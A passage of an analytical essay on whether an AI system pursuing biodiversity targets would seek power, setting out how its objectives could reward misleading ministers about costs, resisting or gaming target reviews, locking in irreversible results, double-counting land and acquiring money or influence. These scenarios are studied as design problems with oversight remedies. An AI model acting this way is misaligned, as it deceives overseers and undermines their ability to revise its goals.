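Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of convergence often run together:

1. Some things, such as money, would help agents with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Most people accept the first claim about money and act on the second by going to work, but very few rob banks or try to rule the world, because they also care about other things, including other people. An argument for the third claim has to show that an AI system would care so little about anything else that it would accept a catastrophe in exchange for power. Thorstad finds no such argument in the theorems.

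Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by assuming, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's desires are random. In any single choice between two acts, such desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. With more acts or several stages, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

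The bias towards later choices differs from a bias towards power, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying.

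Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their titles suggest. Tarsney's agents judge a position by the final outcomes it allows. Gallow's may also care how they reach an outcome, so one of them might dislike taking power regardless of what it leads to. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. But the designers of a conservation system know a lot about its goal and can build in an aversion to power.

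Tarsney also accepts that power is hard to compare without knowing the agent's goal. In an example with three possible outcomes, one position lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An "easy to please" agent, which values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second, so it prefers to rule out the worst result. A "hard to please" agent, which values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, has an expected value of 1/2 in the first position and 3/5 in the second, so it prefers the better chance of the best result.

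The kind of power that helps an AI system meet a 30 per cent conservation target changes as the conserved area grows. At 18.45 per cent, most futures miss the target, so the system benefits from anything that makes success more likely, such as money to buy land. Once the area is well above 30 per cent, most futures are acceptable, and the useful power is the ability to block the few that would bring the area back below the target.

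Tarsney thinks convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most maximisers would have reason to seek such power unless they already expected a very good result without it. The theory may predict little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. A regional land system is in this kind of world, since it has to deal with courts, ministries and thousands of owners. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise treat the value of extra resources as dependent on the system and its constraints.

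*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses an argument for resource acquisition that doesn't assume random goals or near-absolute power. The argument uses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that divides the universe into regions. The agent adds up its utility across the regions and can move resources between them. It prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. A system told to conserve 30 per cent of one region would be indifferent to the region next door and to the local hospital's budget, and it would gain by taking money from either while it was short of its target. Thorstad objects that the model assumes an agent without moral understanding or motivation. That seems right, so the assumption of indifference is the part to examine. Capping the objective would end the gain from draining other regions once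 the target was secure, but the system might already have taken the hospital's money by then.

### When acquisition is the task

In the usual examples of instrumental convergence, the resource an agent acquires is separate from its goal. If an agent meant to make paperclips starts buying land, its owners have a warning sign. But Target 3 measures land under conservation, so a conservation system that buys land may simply be carrying out its assigned task.

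However, conserved land counts toward the target no matter who owns it. A farmer who signs a conservation agreement or a community that wins recognition for its forest can add as much to the total as a purchase does. Overseers can therefore track both the share of land under conservation and the share the system itself controls. More conserved land is progress, but any growth in the system's control needs a separate justification, such as owners who want to sell and no public agency able to take the land.

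Raising money can also be part of the task. Target 19 calls for mobilising at least $200 billion a year for biodiversity, and UNEP FI, the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, notes that the Cali Resource Mobilization Strategy, a finance plan under the Convention, has the same minimum. Countries mobilised an average of about $46.5 billion a year from 2020 to 2023, according to figures in Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*, so a system in charge of Target 19 would have to more than quadruple the annual flow. Its whole purpose would be to raise money, with no upper limit, but the target doesn't require any of that money to pass through the system's own account.

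Influence is the hardest of the three to limit because no target states how much is enough, whereas land has a target in percentage points and money has one in dollars. Dialogue Earth puts protected land and water at roughly 23 per cent worldwide by 2030 if countries carry out their national commitments, so reaching 30 per cent means persuading governments to promise more. The Convention on Biological Diversity lists aligning national budgets and economic decisions with the framework among the priorities of the Yerevan Pathway. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported that the recommendations behind the Pathway also called for "whole-of-government approaches". A system working on the framework would therefore have a legitimate reason to seek influence over finance and agriculture ministries.

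### An adviser, a spender and a fundraiser

How much a system should acquire depends on the job people give it. As before, 18.45 per cent of the region is conserved now, each extra point costs $2 million, and the standard deviation is 2 points. Aiming for 33.3 per cent therefore requires 14.85 more points, which cost $29.7 million. The table shows what the target would justify for three systems.

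| System | Land | Money | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | None | None | Honest advice to the people who asked for it |
| Fixed-budget spender | 14.85 points under conservation | Up to $29.7 million of its budget | Negotiation with landowners |
| Fundraiser and buyer | 14.85 points under conservation | $29.7 million, plus any approved management costs | Negotiation and open appeals to donors |

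The adviser needs data and enough computing power to compare plans. It has no use for land or money of its own, but its objective may still reward influence. Suppose its plan is certain to reach 30 per cent if ministers adopt it, and the region otherwise stays at 18.45. An honest account of the costs gives a 60 per cent chance of adoption, and an account that understates them gives 80 per cent. Under the capped objective, the adviser's expected score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 18.45 = 25.38 if it is honest and 27.69 if it understates the costs, so it gains 2.31 points by misleading the ministers. If its owners scored it on the accuracy of its forecasts instead, understating the costs would lower its score.

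The second system can spend money but not raise it. With a budget of $40 million, it could meet the 95 per cent standard and have $10.3 million left. Under a capped objective with no charge for spending, it would spend the whole budget and aim for 38.45 per cent, because each extra percentage point still slightly reduces the chance of a shortfall. Under the least-cost rule, it would return the surplus.

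A budget that is too small gives the system a strong incentive to get it raised, or to make landowners bear costs that the budget should cover. With $20 million, the system can aim for only 28.45 per cent and has about a 22 per cent chance of reaching 30 per cent. Another $1 million would buy half a percentage point of land and add about 0.37 to the capped score. A fixed budget limits acquisition only if the system can't influence the people who set it.

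*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, explains why whoever controls an AI agent's computing power has leverage over what the agent does. The agent needs computing power to run at all, and with more of it the agent can run larger swarms and take more reasoning steps. This dependence also gives the agent a reason to want its own income. The owners would keep their leverage if they paid for its computing from a separate account that the agent couldn't use for land or anything else.

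The fundraiser and buyer has the most room to go too far. Its target justifies the same 14.85 points of land, and it can stop raising money for purchases at $29.7 million. But Target 3 also requires effective management. If that costs $100,000 a year for each point, the new reserves will need about $1.5 million a year. An endowment that earns 3 per cent a year after inflation would have to hold $49.5 million to pay for this indefinitely, bringing the total to $79.2 million, more than two and a half times the cost of the land.

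The same target can therefore reasonably justify very different amounts of fundraising. The system could justify raising even more by assuming lower investment returns or higher ranger wages. Its owners would need to set these assumptions themselves, and they could have a public agency hold the endowment so that the system never controls it.

Support for protected and conserved areas fell from more than $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year, putting global conservation bargain under strain*. When donors are giving less, an AI system that persuades them to fund one region may take money from reserves in another, while its own figures show only success. To discourage this, its owners could count only money that donors would not otherwise have given to conservation, although that is hard to establish. Asking donors which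 grants they had cut to make room for the new one would catch some of the worst cases.

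## Making the result hard to undo

An endowment that pays rangers indefinitely makes sense only if the land is to stay conserved indefinitely, which a target for 2030 may not require. If the target does require this, the system has to account for people who will later want the land for something else. Entrenchment means making an outcome hard for others to reverse or revise, so it protects against their later decisions, whereas a margin protects against chance.

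If a region's legislature might release 6 percentage points of conserved land in 2032, a system could conserve 6 extra points beforehand, which would leave the legislators free to choose. Alternatively, it could sign contracts that make any release illegal. Under the least-cost rule, it would choose the contracts if they cost less than the extra land.

### What the time clause rewards

The target "Reach 30 per cent on 31 December 2030" gives a system no reason to maintain that level in 2031. Buying the 14.85 points of land that the region needs would cost $29.7 million, while leasing them for a year at $60,000 a point would cost about $0.9 million. A system following the least-cost rule therefore chooses the leases, and the land returns to its old uses when they expire.

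"Reach 30 per cent and keep it" removes this loophole but makes every possible reversal a threat to the target. The table assumes that the region has reached 30 per cent and that the chance of a reversal large enough to bring it back below 30 per cent is the same each year.

| Annual chance of reversal | Chance of no reversal in 20 years | Chance of no reversal in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
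| 1% | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.26% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.05% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If a system's result has a 2% risk of being undone each year, and the system must be 95% sure that the result will last 20 years, it has to cut that annual risk by almost nine-tenths. If the target has no end date, any constant risk, however small, eventually drives the chance of success towards zero, so the system would have to keep reducing the risk for ever. Much of that risk comes from elections, court cases and landowners changing their minds.

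A milder clause gives one point for each year that the region ends at or above 30 per cent, up to 2050. With an annual risk of 2% and no recovery after a reversal, the system's expected score is 16.3 points out of 20. Halving the risk adds only 1.7 points. The system also gains by restoring land after a reversal, whereas under the all-or-nothing clause it has nothing left to gain once the total has fallen below 30 per cent.

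Another way to write "keep" is to forbid the system to let its expected success fall. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, this was the requirement that an agent could meet by blinding itself. The reason is a basic rule of probability. If p is today's forecast and p′ is tomorrow's, after new evidence, then

E[p′] = p

If the forecast is 0.95 and a survey has an 80 per cent chance of raising it to 0.99, the survey must also have a 20 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.79, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95. The only way an agent can guarantee that its forecast never falls is to avoid any information that could change it. A requirement about the land itself, measured by someone else, doesn't have this flaw.

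### How often governments reverse protection

Conservationists have good reason to want permanence. In *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) and its conservation implications*, Mascia and Pailler (2011) searched publications and news reports and found 89 cases since 1900 in which a government had weakened a protected area's rules (downgrading), shrunk the area (downsizing) or abolished it (degazettement). Policy had generally assumed that protected areas were permanent.

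In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) later counted 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments had removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened it on another 1.66 million. Much of the rise from 89 comes from better searching, but 78 per cent of the cases happened in 2000 or later. Where the team knew the cause, 62 per cent of cases involved industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mines and dams, and 28 per cent involved local land pressures and claims.

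Countries have expanded marine protected areas quickly to meet the Convention's targets. *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) in marine protected areas* (Albrecht, Cook and colleagues, 2021) describes widespread legal rollbacks there too. This doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the rollbacks, but it shows that protection established in time to meet a target may not last.

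Downgrading accounts for 2,705 of the 3,749 cases (72 per cent), and a downgraded park keeps its full area on the map. A system scored only on area would lose nothing by letting a mining company into a reserve in return for leaving the boundary alone. In 2019 the official database of protected areas lacked information on legal changes, as Golden Kroner and colleagues point out, so it would not have shown such a deal.

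The history of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska shows why ordinary politics worries conservationists. The US Congress approved oil and gas development there in 2017, after 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years. Supporters of drilling had to win only once. Governments later reversed 24 per cent of all the recorded rollbacks, but some of the damage done in the meantime lasts much longer than the law that allowed it. A legislature that protects an old forest can still decide to log it later, but if it logs the forest first, a new law can't bring it back for centuries.

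Golden Kroner and colleagues propose legal safeguards against hasty rollbacks of protected areas. Governments could require an impact study, public consultation and a separate debate, so that nobody can slip a rollback into an unrelated bill. They could also require approval from a level of government at least as high as the one that created the area, and new protection elsewhere when a loss is unavoidable. *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), a study of rollbacks in Myanmar, likewise recommends evaluating proposals thoroughly and setting a firm policy on them.

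Under private law, a landowner can also grant a conservation easement, which gives up the right to develop the land, often permanently and on behalf of all later owners. Public databases can record how firmly land is protected. In the US database, land in the top class must have permanent protection from conversion and a mandatory management plan, according to *Carbon benefits from protected areas in the conterminous United States*.

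Legal permanence doesn't guarantee an ecological result. *Improving the role of global conservation treaties* notes that development outside their borders threatens many natural World Heritage Sites, even though their treaty has comparatively strict monitoring and enforcement.

A capable system might therefore seek influence over national law. Single legal actions that affected several protected areas at once accounted for 89 per cent of the rollbacks, so this influence would prevent more reversals than well-drafted contracts for individual reserves. It is also much harder for citizens to take back.

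### Reasons to leave a way back

Of the 269 American rollbacks in the 2019 count, 186 came from a 2016 rule that provisionally allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in national parks for traditional purposes, as long as this had no significant ecological impact. Each was formally a downgrade, but very different from the Arctic refuge case. A system that treated every loosening of the rules as a threat would have opposed this modest restoration of rights.

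The framework itself protects such rights. Under Target 21, people may use traditional knowledge only with the free, prior and informed consent of the communities that hold it, and Target 22 calls for respect for indigenous peoples' rights over their lands. But according to the August draft of the review decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2026), national targets reflect land rights less well than participation, and the indicator for land tenure in traditional territories is among the least reported. An AI system relying on official data would often be unable to identify whose land it was locking up, so it would need to be able to give the land back if the rights holders were identified later.

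Planners may also learn that a reserve contains less of a rare habitat than they thought, or a warming climate may push a butterfly uphill and out of the area meant for it. *Representation of Ecological Systems within the Protected Areas Network* discusses replacing costly protected areas that contribute little with better ones, and suggests that this could matter more as temperature and rainfall shift. It acknowledges that supporters of an existing area may refuse to give it up. Governments have made few such swaps. In the 2019 count from PADDDtracker, a database of legal rollbacks, only 1.7 per cent of the cases with a known cause fell under "conservation planning", the category for changes meant to make protection work better.

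Entrenchment can also cause overshoot. Suppose a region conserves 30 per cent of its land, and each decade species move out of reserves that cover 3 per cent of the region. If the region can release those reserves, it can protect the land the species move to and stay at 30 per cent. If it can't, it must conserve another 3 per cent of its land each decade to keep the same amount of useful habitat, and after 50 years it will be conserving 45 per cent.

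### When people plan to change the target

A system may also want to protect the target itself. Omohundro and Bostrom include this among the things that most agents would have reason to do, and Bostrom calls it goal-content integrity. The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent judges possible futures by its present objective.
2. If people change that objective, the agent will later work towards something else.
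3. Judged by the present objective, the result will usually be worse than if the agent had carried on.
4. So the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

For a fixed environmental target, the third step depends on the direction of the revision. For example, a system might have to bring a region to at least 30 per cent by the end of 2030, with a review due in 2028.

| Outcome of the review | Chance of this outcome | Chance that the region reaches 30 per cent |
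|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Target raised to 40 per cent | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| Smaller area, better habitat | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The overall chance of reaching 30 per cent is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.40 ≈ 0.85. Cancelling the review would raise it to 0.95. Under the best-chance rule, that gain of 0.10 gives the system a reason to cancel. Under a probability floor of 0.95, cancelling may be the only way to comply. But if the reviewers could only keep or raise the target, a system with a simple floor would have no reason to interfere, since any region that reaches 40 per cent has also reached 30.

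International targets have already moved in this direction once. The framework replaced the Aichi Targets, which expired in 2020 almost entirely missed, according to Dialogue Earth. It raised the land target from 17 per cent to 30. A system that only had to meet a minimum of 17 per cent could have accepted the change, but one told to reach 17 per cent as cheaply as possible would have had reason to resist it, because the new target would commit it to spending far more on something its present objective doesn't value.

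A system that expects a review to end its mandate can preserve its results without fighting the review. If it signs 99-year conservation contracts in 2027, the land will stay conserved however the system's instructions change in 2028. The prospect of a review can therefore encourage a system to lock in its results early, even if it would never resist a change to its own objective.

The framework has several such dates. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Multi-year programme of work of the Conference of the Parties* (2022), the Parties decided to review progress at every meeting until 2030. A preliminary schedule put the main review in 2026, discussion of a follow-up to the framework in 2028 and the final assessment in 2030. The 2026 review led to the Yerevan Pathway. According to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026), the pathway is part of the review decision and sets no new targets.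 Dwyer and colleagues reported that the Parties also agreed in Yerevan on criteria for a permanent way of financing conservation after 2030.

They have settled much less about the successor. The August draft included a request for a concrete proposal on how to develop a post-2030 strategic plan between the 2028 and 2030 meetings, but the request was in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators haven't agreed. National reports for the second global review are due by 30 June 2029. *Operationalizing the biodiversity Global Review to strengthen CBD effectiveness* (Landry, 2026) therefore treats the 2026 meeting as the start of a cycle that runs to the end of the decade.

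An AI system working on the framework would thus have a target that the Parties expect to replace. Its owners could tell it to pursue whatever figure the Parties currently set, so that a revision would no longer count as a failure. The system would then have no reason to block a review, but it would have a new reason to influence one. With 18.45 per cent of land conserved, the easiest way to succeed would be to persuade the Parties to lower the target to 20 per cent.

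### A change that nobody can recall

Contracts and laws are at least things that people can rewrite. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread itself through a wild population, may not be. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A common type of gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. Let p be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and c the proportion of cases in which the copying works. If the drive doesn't harm its carriers and mating is random, the share in the next generation is

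p′ = p + cp(1 − p)

With c = 0.9 and a release that makes up 1 per cent of the population's gene copies, the drive's share reaches about 22 per cent after five generations and 99 per cent after ten. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1 per cent. Drives can also destroy a population. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged mosquito colonies with a drive that makes females infertile.

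Conservationists have considered using gene drives against invasive species, the subject of Target 6. On an island where introduced rats eat seabird eggs, trapping might cost $1 million a year, while a drive that would eradicate the rats might cost $5 million once. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government stops paying for the traps, the chance that trapping continues for 20 years is only 36 per cent. A system told to keep the island free of rats would treat it as an advantage of the drive that no later government could cancel it.

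But a few rats could escape by ship and carry the drive to the continent where their species is native and other animals depend on it. Scientists could try to overwrite the drive with a second one, but that would be another self-spreading change and wouldn't bring back the populations already lost. Some proposed drives fade out after a number of generations. They are safer because they need repeated releases, which people could decide to stop, but that same need would count against them under a "keep" clause.

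In 2018, the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for precaution on gene drives and, where appropriate, for the free, prior and informed consent of communities that a release might affect. According to the Convention, they adopted a further decision in Yerevan on synthetic biology, the wider field that includes engineered gene drives.

### Who may undo it, and at what cost

One possible test of whether an outcome's permanence is acceptable is to ask who may undo it, how hard it would be for them to do so, and who decided that it should be that hard.

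| Outcome | Who may undo it | What it would take | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve created by law | The legislature | An impact study, a public hearing and a vote | Yes |
| Land returned to an indigenous community | The community | A decision by its own procedures | Yes |
| Permanent easement from a willing owner | Usually a court | Legal fees and perhaps compensation | Yes, if the system doesn't hold the easement |
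| Land trust run by the system, with no way to close it | Nobody, in practice | Years of litigation | No |
| Gene drive with no limit on its spread | Nobody | No dependable method | Not as the system's own decision |

The test allows some outcomes to be very hard to reverse. A legislature may require a two-thirds majority to shrink a national park, because the citizens bound by that rule can vote to change it. If an AI system secured the same protection by drafting contracts too complicated to undo, the obstacle would come from the system instead. The government should not always hold the power to reverse an outcome, since an indigenous community's land title gives little protection if a ministry can cancel it as easily as a fishing permit.

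Any estimate of how hard a result is to undo also has to include what people would lose in practice. A trust might have a workable closing procedure and still be impossible to close because it pays a third of the region's school budget. Inaction can also have permanent effects, as when rats eat the last seabird's eggs, so a test applied only to interventions would favour waiting even when waiting does more damage. In such a case, the system could set out both risks and leave the choice to the governments and communities concerned.

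For land, the owners could write the test into the time clause by telling the system to keep at least 30 per cent conserved unless the legislature lawfully releases some of it. The system would still have a reason to stop illegal clearing, but a lawful release would no longer count as a failure. But if the conserved share fell to 28 per cent, the system could meet its target by persuading the legislature to release the missing 2 points, so the owners would also have to make sure it gained nothing from any release it had lobbied for.

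## Meeting all 23 targets at once

A system that only has to meet Target 3 has no reason to spare farmland or a hospital's budget. If it must meet all 23 targets at once, it also has to deal with farming, pollution, invasive species, money and people's rights, some of which compete with conserved land. How far this restrains the system depends on which targets support one another and which conflict.

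### How researchers measure the interactions

One common method scores the effect of progress on one target on another, from −3 to +3. At −3, progress on one target cancels progress on the other. At 0 they don't interact, and at +3 they are "indivisible". Researchers developed the scale for the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 United Nations goals with 169 targets. *Towards systemic and contextual priority setting for implementing the 2030 Agenda* applies it to 34 of those targets and says that covering all 169 is probably not feasible. Each pair needs two scores, one for each direction, because restoring a forest may help a fishery that does nothing for the forest. That makes 34 × 33 = 1,122 scores for 34 targets, and 506 for the 23 biodiversity targets.

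Another method is to look for interactions in past data. *Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators* (2026) examines whether changes in the score for one goal predict later changes in another. Of the 84 links it retains, 40 are synergies and 44 are trade-offs. The strongest synergies include those among environmental goals, such as life on land and life below water, while gains in land use trade off against several social and economic goals. Such predictions don't prove causation, and the goals are much broader than the framework's targets.

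In *Achieving global biodiversity goals by 2050 requires urgent and integrated actions* (2022), Leadley, Gonzalez and colleagues estimated how much each target in an early 21-target draft of the framework contributes to the goal of protecting and restoring nature. They took published estimates of the share of nature loss due to each cause, such as land use or pollution, and divided each share among the targets that address that cause. No target accounted for more than 10 to 15 per cent of any one biodiversity outcome. The shares are rough, but they explain why a system that met Target 3 perfectly and ignored the rest would achieve little of the framework's purpose.

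The Convention on Biological Diversity's guidance notes list which targets support one another. Progress on Target 1, which covers spatial planning, directly supports Targets 2, 3, 5, 10 and 12, and progress on Target 2 supports Targets 3, 8, 11 and 12. The lists omit conflicts between targets. The best evidence of those comes from computer models of how several targets could fit on the same land.

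### Conserved land and food

In *Integrated spatial planning for biodiversity conservation and food production* (2021), Fastré, van Zeist and colleagues modelled draft versions of Targets 1 and 3, separately and together. They allocated the world's land to farming and natural habitat for 2030, assuming demand for farm products followed existing trends. They then checked whether 4,323 mammal and 8,541 bird species would have enough habitat to be in the lowest category of extinction risk.

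The integrated plan, based on Target 1, addressed food and species together everywhere outside existing protected areas. The strict plan, based on Target 3, banned farming on about 30 per cent of the world's land, chosen for its biodiversity, and addressed only food elsewhere. The third plan kept the ban and used integrated planning on the remaining land.

| Plan | Mammals at risk | Birds at risk | Pasture shortfall | Food crop shortfall |
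|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 2.7% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Strict 30 per cent | 19.8% | 32.1% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Both | 3.9% | 3.8% | 9.9% | 4.3% |

Combining the plans gave a worse result than integrated planning alone in every column, as one would expect from adding a constraint. The integrated plan could put crops or pasture on 29 per cent of the high-biodiversity land, where doing so did little harm to the species in the model, and the ban prevented this. The paper's figures contradict its text, which describes the combined plan's biodiversity outcome as the best of the three.

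Most of the conflict in these results therefore comes from implementation. Target 3 doesn't require a ban on farming, and its final wording allows sustainable use consistent with conservation. The smaller shortfalls under the integrated plan are harder to avoid, because they come from the demand for food and the habitat that species need. Even that plan required people to manage more than 60 per cent of the land in ways compatible with conservation.

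In *Balancing land use for conservation, agriculture, and renewable energy*, Brock, Roehrdanz and colleagues (2026) added energy to the problem. They divided 160 countries into squares five kilometres wide and gave each square a single use. Their targets for 2050 covered food and energy production, habitat for 7,199 vertebrate species, and benefits that people get from nature, such as pollination and clean water. They ran the model with production first, with nature first, and with all the targets together.

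| Order of planning | Species targets met | Countries' targets for nature's benefits met | Food and energy targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production first | 88% | 62% | 94% |
| Together | 99% | 84% | 87% |
| Nature first | Over 99% | 96% | 74% |

No order of planning met every target. In these runs, the model could conserve as much land as the species and other natural targets required, 56 per cent of all land. When Brock and colleagues limited conservation to 30 per cent of each country, the plans met the targets for fewer than half of the species, whatever the planning order. A government could therefore meet the figure in Target 3 exactly and still leave most of these species without the habitat they need.

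The framework may still be achievable. The researchers chose the species targets themselves, along with a target of keeping 90 per cent of nature's current benefits. They also allowed only one use per square, which excluded solar panels above crops and wind turbines in fields, so they describe the extra land required as an upper bound. In a separate test, they planned crops, solar power and wind power independently and found that only 2 to 3 per cent of the solar and wind land overlapped with new cropland. Sharing land between these uses would save some of it, but the larger savings would have to come from better yields, lower demand or building on already developed land.

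Sometimes two targets conflict only over which land to protect. *Synergies and trade-offs in achieving global biodiversity targets* (Di Marco, Butchart and colleagues, 2016), a study of the earlier Aichi Targets, compared placing new protected areas where deforestation was fastest with placing them where forest animals stood to lose the most habitat. The two networks overlapped by about 73 per cent, but the one designed for animals safeguarded about 30 per cent more carbon than the one based on deforestation.

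### Climate planting and habitat

Many plans for limiting global warming rely on planting forests, or on growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide released when power stations burn them. Both take a lot of land. *Biodiversity implications of land-intensive carbon dioxide removal* (Prütz, Rogelj and colleagues, 2026) compares the land that climate models assign to these methods with places where the climate would still suit at least 75 per cent of the species now living there. It uses data on about 135,000 species.

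Under current policies, less than 6 per cent of these refuges would go to forest planting or fuel crops. The share rises to as much as 9 per cent in scenarios that limit warming to 2°C, and 13 per cent in those that limit it to 1.5°C. The team also applied a strict reading of Target 1, which calls for the loss of areas of high biodiversity importance to fall close to zero, by excluding today's biodiversity hotspots. This ruled out more than half of the land that the 2°C scenario set aside for forest planting and fuel crops by 2050.

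Where land planned for carbon removal overlaps with refuges for biodiversity, the two uses don't always conflict. Replanting a cleared forest with varied native trees can store carbon and restore habitat, while planting trees on natural savanna destroys the habitat of species that need open ground. Removing carbon dioxide also limits the warming that would make refuges unsuitable, and Prütz and colleagues estimate that it could prevent up to about 25 per cent of the refuge loss due to warming. The net effect depends heavily on whether refuges recover after temperatures peak and fall. Fuel crops are harder to reconcile with biodiversity than native forests, so the conflict comes partly from the choice of method and partly from how much carbon the plans have to remove.

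Wu, Frank and colleagues (2025) linked climate and economic models to biodiversity models in *Challenges and enablers of co-achieving ambitious global climate and biodiversity targets*. They found that adding conservation measures to a 1.5°C pathway could double the carbon price needed to stay on it. In the models, pursuing both aims raised average farm prices by 35 to 53 per cent in 2070 and reduced food consumption. More productive pasture and other ways of removing carbon lowered the extra cost of the climate target. The 1.5°C limit comes from the Paris Agreement rather than the framework, so a system given only the 23 targets might not treat a higher carbon price as a problem.

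### Strict protection and people's rights

The quickest way to increase the official conserved area may be to draw a boundary and keep people out. Reed, Barlow and colleagues point out in *Social justice and inclusive conservation must guide GBF implementation* that strictly protected areas have often displaced local and indigenous people or cut them off from land they rely on for food. They also cite evidence that reserves allowing several uses can respond better than strict reserves to social and environmental problems.

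Evictions would breach the conditions attached to Target 3, so the wording of the targets doesn't create this conflict. Under the guidance notes, any decision about indigenous territories also needs free, prior and informed consent. But Target 3 doesn't specify what kind of protection to use, and its headline indicator measures only coverage. The conflict arises when someone pursues the indicator and ignores the target's conditions, as a system scored only on coverage would do by design.

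Governments have been selective too. In *Avoid Cherry‐Picking Targets and Embrace Holistic Conservation*, Reed and colleagues reviewed the first 19 national plans written under the framework. Sixteen contained specific commitments to protect more land or sea, while most didn't mention indigenous issues. Requiring an AI system to meet every target would prevent it from cherry-picking, if some plan could meet them all.

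### A land budget that doesn't add up

The feasible set contains every combination of results that some available plan can achieve. If the combination people ask for is outside this set, no available plan can achieve it. An invented region shows how this can happen even when each target looks modest on its own.

| Use | Land needed (per cent of the region) |
|---|---|
| Conservation | 30 |
| Food | 45 |
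| Climate planting | 20 |
| Settlement | 10 |
| Total | 105 |

If each hectare can have only one use, the plan is impossible. Let c, f, p and s be the shares of land that serve the four uses, and let o be the share that serves two of them. A plan fits if

c + f + p + s − o ≤ 100

At least 5 per cent of the region must therefore serve two uses. The region could restore native forest on 5 per cent of its land, which would count towards both climate planting and conservation, or allow light grazing in some of its reserves. It could also raise yields by an eighth, so that farming 40 per cent of the land would produce as much food as farming 45 per cent did before.

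A system could also cheat by planting rows of eucalyptus and recording them as both climate planting and conserved habitat. The recorded total would be 100, but the region would have only 25 points of real habitat. Tight targets increase the reward for this kind of double counting, so someone other than the system should decide which overlaps are genuine.

Suppose independent ecologists find that 10 points of genuine overlap are possible. The four uses then need 95 points, which leaves 5 spare. If the system put all the spare land into conservation, conservation would reach 35 per cent. Going further would take land that another target needs, so the floors for food, planting and settlement together set an implicit ceiling of 35 per cent on conservation.

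### When no plan meets every target

If the region's land allows no overlap, every plan falls short by 5 points in total. A system that accepts only plans meeting all four targets would therefore reject them all. The best-chance rule gives no reason to choose one lawful plan over another either, because each has zero probability of complete success. It would favor any plan with a positive probability, however small, such as a legal fight to annex land from a neighboring region.

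To get a sensible answer, people have to tell the system how to compare failures. They can rank the targets and meet them in order, or they can measure each shortfall and combine the measurements. prioritizr's *Add minimum shortfall objective* does the latter within a fixed budget:

Minimise Σⱼ wⱼ(yⱼ / Tⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the amount by which the plan misses the target Tⱼ, and wⱼ is a weight that people choose. Dividing by the target turns every shortfall into a fraction, so hectares of forest and numbers of nesting sites can go into the same sum. The alternative in prioritizr's *Add minimum largest shortfall objective* minimizes only the largest of these fractions.

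The table shows how the region would divide its 100 points of land under each rule.

| Rule | Conservation | Food | Climate planting | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the targets in the order shown | 30 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Smallest total shortfall, equal weights | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Smallest total shortfall, double weight on food | 25 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Smallest worst shortfall | 28.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 9.5 |

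With equal weights, the whole loss falls on food. Five percentage points are only a ninth of the food target but half of the settlement target, so a shortfall in food counts less. Doubling the weight on food shifts the entire loss to conservation. A seemingly technical choice of weights can therefore decide whether farmers or wildlife lose 5 per cent of the region.

All of these rules reward a system for reducing a shortfall, but none rewards it for going past a target. Under the equal weights, one more point of land for food would improve the score by 1/45. The system would gain the same amount if it got that point by lobbying for new farmland, and it would keep gaining until the shortfall was gone. If the land can never meet all four targets, some shortfall will always remain, so reducing it works like an open-ended goal. Only a limit on money, time or permitted methods would then give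 the system a reason to stop.

The worst-shortfall rule can leave land unused even when targets are unmet. Suppose only 9 points of land are suitable for building, so settlement must end up 10 per cent short. Because only the largest shortfall counts, the rule is satisfied if the other uses are also 10 per cent short, at 27, 40.5 and 18 points. That leaves 5.5 points of land unused, although sharing them out would cut the other three shortfalls to about 4 per cent. The prioritizr documentation warns that such solutions may spend only a small part of the budget. In this case, an AI system would stop working on the other targets, but it would have a strong incentive to get permission to build where building is now forbidden.

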